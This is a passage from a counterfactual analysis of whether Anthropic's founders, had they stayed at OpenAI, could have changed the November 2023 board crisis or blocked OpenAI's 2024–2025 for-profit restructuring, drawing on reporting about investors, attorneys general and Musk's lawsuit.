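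Altman might have avoided another complaint if OpenAI had kept to its original plan and launched ChatGPT in March 2023. The directors had already seen GPT-4, so that launch would have surprised them less than the hurried one in November 2022. Zilis said that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside the company. If the rumour about Claude caused the rush, the departure of Anthropic's founders contributed to that complaint too.

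More information could equally have led to more conflict. The directors would have heard about Altman's behaviour sooner, and from people who already distrusted him. The veto would have given him a reason to want the Amodeis gone, just as D'Angelo's closer supervision may have given him a reason to want a new director. Had the group stayed, fewer safety problems would have gone undisclosed, but Altman could still have promised two people the same job and owned the start-up fund.

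### Whether the staff would still have chosen Altman

Even a better-prepared board would have faced pressure from employees and Microsoft. Anthropic had 160 people in the summer of 2023. If all of them had worked at OpenAI instead and none had signed the letter, the 738 signatures would still have come from about four-fifths of a combined staff of 930.

When OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit in November 2023, the directors risked losing almost everyone who could build the next model. Who refused to sign might therefore have mattered more than how many refused. If Amodei, Brown and Kaplan had been ready to stay, OpenAI would have kept people who knew how to train a new model, which in reality they had just done at Anthropic with a much smaller staff. Employees might also have hesitated to sign if their head of research had told them in detail why Altman had to go, because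 many of them were defending Altman without knowing what the directors had against him.

The financial pressure would have been much the same. The employees' shares were valuable because ChatGPT had succeeded, and launching it a few months later would have changed the share price more than how much the shares mattered to employees. Brockman would still have supported Altman, and some of the staff had found the Amodeis arrogant. Microsoft would still have owned the computers. At the height of the crisis, Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning it supplied OpenAI's computing, sold products based on its models and had access to its technology. If Nadella had wanted Altman back, Amodei would have had to start his new job by winning over the company all his research depended on.

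In *staying on existing terms*, a confrontation between Altman and the board by the end of 2023 would still have been more likely than not, because the vacant seats and most of the complaints did not depend on Anthropic. Altman would probably have survived it, as he did in reality. A veto would have removed several of the complaints about safety reviews, and the most likely cause of a crisis would have been Altman's attempt to take it back. The directors could then have given the staff a simple reason for firing him and named a successor the same day. That would have made his removal more likely to last, provided that Sutskever accepted Amodei. In a *delayed departure*, the group's resignation could itself have started the crisis. In 2020 the board let Amodei go and kept Altman, but after March 2023 four of its members might have taken a second warning from their head of research much more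 seriously.

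## Whether they could have stopped OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

In December 2024, the board that formed after Altman's return in November 2023 proposed ending the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. It dropped the proposal five months later under pressure from two state governments. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the limits on investors' profits but let the nonprofit keep choosing the company's directors. Outside opponents improved the terms but did not stop the change. Anthropic's founders might have done better from inside, but they would have had no vote on the restructuring and might not have objected to all of it.

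### How the plan changed

OpenAI (2024) proposed to separate the nonprofit from the capped-profit company it had controlled since 2019. A public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI and that it now needed far more. Investors providing that much money wanted "conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

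Leike and Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024, criticised the plan. Brundage saw "red flags" and worried that a rich but separate nonprofit would leave the company free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. It credited talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. It still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not now that there were many strong companies.

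That September OpenAI reached a non-binding agreement with Microsoft, and *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) said the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the new company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

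Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed the plan, compares the result with what came before:

| Subject | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board | The company's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
| Mission or profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission only, for safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
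| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent and the warrant, but no profits above the caps |
| Authority over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special authority |
| Merge-and-assist clause | In the charter | Not mentioned | In the charter, which the company adopted |

The opponents called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. They most regretted that the nonprofit had lost its authority over AGI, because OpenAI had created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to fund AGI development. They also disliked the warrant, which could give the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when the public needed caution.

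### What investors could take back

OpenAI had already raised money on the understanding that it would restructure. In October 2024 it took $6.6 billion from investors who valued it at $157 billion. They received notes that would convert into shares if OpenAI met certain conditions within two years. If it failed, they could ask for their money back or try to negotiate a larger stake, according to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*.

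Other reports describe the penalty slightly differently. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reports that only some investors could renegotiate or reclaim their money. The Peak, citing documents that the New York Times had seen, reported that the money would turn into debt. The sum was large compared with OpenAI's spending on training models that year, which The Peak put at about $7 billion.

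A $40 billion round in early 2025 had an earlier deadline. OpenAI had to become a fully for-profit company by the end of that year or lose up to $10 billion, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secures $40B in Historic Funding Round*. Across the two rounds, missing the deadlines could have cost OpenAI as much as $16.6 billion, more than Microsoft had invested in it from 2019 to 2023.

Despite these terms, the investors accepted OpenAI's retreat in May 2025. Altman said SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, still planned to invest up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reports that he called the compromise good enough that investors were "happy to continue to fund us". Altman had an obvious reason to sound confident,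 but OpenAI did complete the restructuring two months before the deadline, with the nonprofit still appointing the directors.

Investors evidently cared more about getting ordinary shares than about who appointed the board. OpenAI could therefore agree fairly easily to keep the nonprofit in control, but keeping the profit caps would have been extremely hard. Before 2021 the group had won the demands that were easy for OpenAI to grant and lost the ones that were hard. If that pattern had held, the group could have helped to save the nonprofit's control but not the caps.

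### Who could have blocked it

Five sets of people had some power to stop the restructuring or make it fail:

| Who | Their power | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's board | Its approval was necessary | Approved the terms unanimously |
| The two attorneys general | Could go to court to protect the charity | Obtained conditions, then chose not to object |
| Microsoft | Held contracts and capped profit rights that the plan had to replace | Agreed, and took about 27 per cent |
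| Other investors | Could reclaim or withhold money | Accepted the compromise |
| The courts | Could block or undo the change | Dismissed Musk's lawsuit as too late |

Altman, as a director, was the only executive or researcher with a formal vote. If Amodei had still been vice president of research, he would have had to persuade one of the parties listed in the table. He would have had little hope of recruiting Microsoft and the other investors, who stood to gain from uncapped profits, so his remaining options would have been the board and the attorneys general.

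### What the attorneys general obtained

In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published its plan. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

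The main conditions appear in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

- **Directors.** The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
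- **Releases.** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- **Supervision.** Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. The nonprofit must give his office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a change to the company's mission.

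These conditions cover two things Amodei had fought for. He had wanted to protect the merge-and-assist clause from Microsoft in 2019, and a Delaware official later called the charter, which contains the clause, "one of the key concessions that we got". But the clause is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain concludes that it does not legally bind the company.

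He had also wanted someone other than Altman to have the power to stop a release. The board had given its safety committee that power in September 2024, less than a month before Jennings opened her review. The attorneys general later made that power much harder for OpenAI to withdraw.

The nonprofit's control has several weak points. Seven of the eight directors that OpenAI lists for the Foundation also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general required a second Foundation director to leave the company's board within a year. Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Shareholders other than the Foundation owned 74 per cent of the company at closing. If every share carried an equal vote, they could have reached two-thirds on their own, but only if nearly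 all of them agreed.

The nonprofit could choose to give up its control. Its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, and the California agreement lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to surrender those shares. Bonta's office would have time to examine such a change and could go to court, but it would have no veto under the agreement.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. He overlooks the nonprofit directors' firing of the chief executive in November 2023, but they had to take him back within five days, so the episode hardly shows that the nonprofit could impose its values.

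### Letters, a brief and a lawsuit

Twelve former OpenAI employees joined the opposition in April 2025 by asking the judge in Musk's lawsuit to hear their views, and one called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). They argued that the nonprofit "would fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up control (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). The judge rejected their brief because it made factual claims and did not help her decide the legal questions.

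Less than two weeks later, former employees published an open letter with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Margaret Mitchell and Stuart Russell, Fortune reported. One of its organisers was Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired in 2017. OpenAI announced its retreat within two weeks of the letter. The letter may have encouraged the state attorneys general to ask for more, but it cannot have started their review, which was already six months old.

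Musk's lawsuit was the only challenge that could have undone the whole structure. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a business. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* lists his demands, including removing both men, dismantling the for-profit company and paying up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jurors thought he had known about the conduct he complained of for longer than the three-year time limit. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026). Fortune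 (2026) reported that the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult to win.

OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Amodei would have faced the same accusation if he had led a campaign against the restructuring while at Anthropic. As an OpenAI executive, he would have been a more credible witness because he would have had no rival company to benefit. He would also have had access to more information. OpenAI had not published the details of its profit caps, so campaigners could not work out whether the nonprofit's new stake was a fair exchange. But Jennings's advisers were already examining that question, and Amodei might have told them little that they couldn't learn from OpenAI's documents.

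### Karnofsky's objection in 2019

The closest precedent for opposition on the board came when OpenAI created the capped-profit company. Karnofsky, then a director, objected that the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

He reportedly then voted against the plan. A lawyer for the board said his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The minutes recorded his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI maintains that he abstained.

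In both accounts, OpenAI went ahead with the restructuring. One unhappy director could not stop a change that the others wanted, even when the company was small and had not yet received Microsoft's first billion dollars. Nobody has reported that Amodei joined Karnofsky's protest, and he stayed at OpenAI for almost two more years.

But if the lawyer did say this, the remark suggests that a recorded vote against the plan could have mattered outside the boardroom. Karnofsky's complaint was about whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price, and more than five years later Jennings hired Moelis to check this, among other things. An official who learned in 2019 that a director had voted no on those grounds might have investigated then, when OpenAI had few investors to satisfy.

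By 2024 a dissenting vote would have added less, because Jennings opened her review in response to news reports and didn't need a director to alert her. A dissenter could still have told her which terms the board had argued about and what it had been willing to give up.

### Whether the group would have opposed it

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its early days, and Altman cited it in May 2025 as one of the companies that had made this form standard for AGI laboratories. Its founders could hardly have argued that the form itself was unacceptable. They also never capped their investors' profits, although they knew OpenAI's caps well.

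Anthropic's founders let a trust elect most of their company's board, so they would probably have objected to OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit as an ordinary minority shareholder. They would have had less reason to object to the final version, in which the nonprofit appoints every director. On paper, OpenAI's safety committee can also stop the release of a model, a power Anthropic's trust lacks.

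The group would also have become richer when OpenAI removed the profit caps, because the 2019 structure had capped employees' profits as well as investors'. This might not have swayed them. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, and Amodei rejected OpenAI's terms in 2020 when staying would have been the safer choice. But opposing the change would have meant asking colleagues to give up large gains too, and most of those colleagues had signed a letter in 2023 to bring Altman back.

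Of all the terms, Anthropic's founders would have had the most reason to fight for the authority over AGI. Amodei had worried since 2019 that Microsoft could obstruct the charter, and the restructuring gave Microsoft rights to technology developed after AGI. This term would also have been among the hardest to win. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that such authority might be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, because buyers would want to know that the company could sell its most valuable product.

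### Board seats, a veto and resignations

The group might have had allies on the board if Karnofsky had kept his seat and Amodei had gained one in a settlement. Both would have had to stay on the board after it fired Altman in November 2023. A director who voted to fire him would probably have lost his seat afterwards, and one who sided with him would have been less likely to lead a revolt against him a year later.

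Even if two allies had stayed on the board, the other directors would still have been unanimous. Karnofsky would also have had a conflict of interest, because the vote would have affected the value of his wife's shares. The two could have delayed the plan, asked for a second valuation and told the attorneys general why they disagreed, but they could not have blocked it unless several other directors changed their minds.

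A release veto would not have covered the company's legal structure, so in *staying with a veto* the group could not have stopped the plan directly, but the veto could have helped indirectly. The California agreement preserves the safety committee's approval right "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. If OpenAI's safety team had been exercising a veto for several years, the attorneys general could have insisted on keeping that veto instead of a power the board had granted only weeks before the review. Investors would have resisted, since they would have been buying ordinary shares in a company whose employees could stop its next product. A compromise might have moved the final decision to the nonprofit's committee, where it is now, but with a stronger safety staff advising it.

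Threats to resign would have been less useful than in 2020. Murati, the chief research officer Bob McGrew and a vice president of research, Barret Zoph, all left shortly before the October 2024 funding round. ITPro reported that some observers wondered whether investors would hesitate, but the round closed anyway. Another seven senior departures might have worried investors, especially if the people leaving were training the next model, and would have worried them more if the seven had said publicly that the nonprofit was giving away its authority.

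The best time to threaten to leave would have been the autumn of 2024, before OpenAI announced anything. The board could then have kept the nonprofit in control without an embarrassing retreat, and investors later proved willing to accept nonprofit control. The group might therefore have secured it in December 2024, five months before the attorneys general did. A threat to leave unless OpenAI kept the profit caps would probably have failed, because the board would have had to weigh seven people against billions of dollars.

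All this assumes the group was still at OpenAI. In the *staying on existing terms* scenario, that seems doubtful by 2024, given how often the group's members had already quarrelled with Altman. In the *delayed departure* scenario, they would have been in the same position as the former employees who wrote to the court, though better known and perhaps with their own company, younger than Anthropic was.

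In the *change of chief executive* scenario, Amodei would have negotiated with the same investors, and at Anthropic he accepted ordinary shareholders. So he would probably still have replaced the capped-profit company, perhaps sooner, but without first proposing to end the nonprofit's control.

Anthropic's absence could have affected OpenAI's caps on investors' returns more than its founders' arguments inside the company would have. Altman justified removing the caps by pointing to the number of strong competitors. The Peak reported that OpenAI also asked its backers in 2024 not to invest in rival start-ups, so it knew they had other choices. Without Anthropic, an investor who wanted a large stake in a leading independent lab would have had fewer options, and OpenAI might have kept the caps for another funding round or two. It would still have been competing with Google and Meta, which could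 pay for their computers with profits from other businesses. By 2025 or 2026, OpenAI would probably have needed more money than investors would provide for a limited return.
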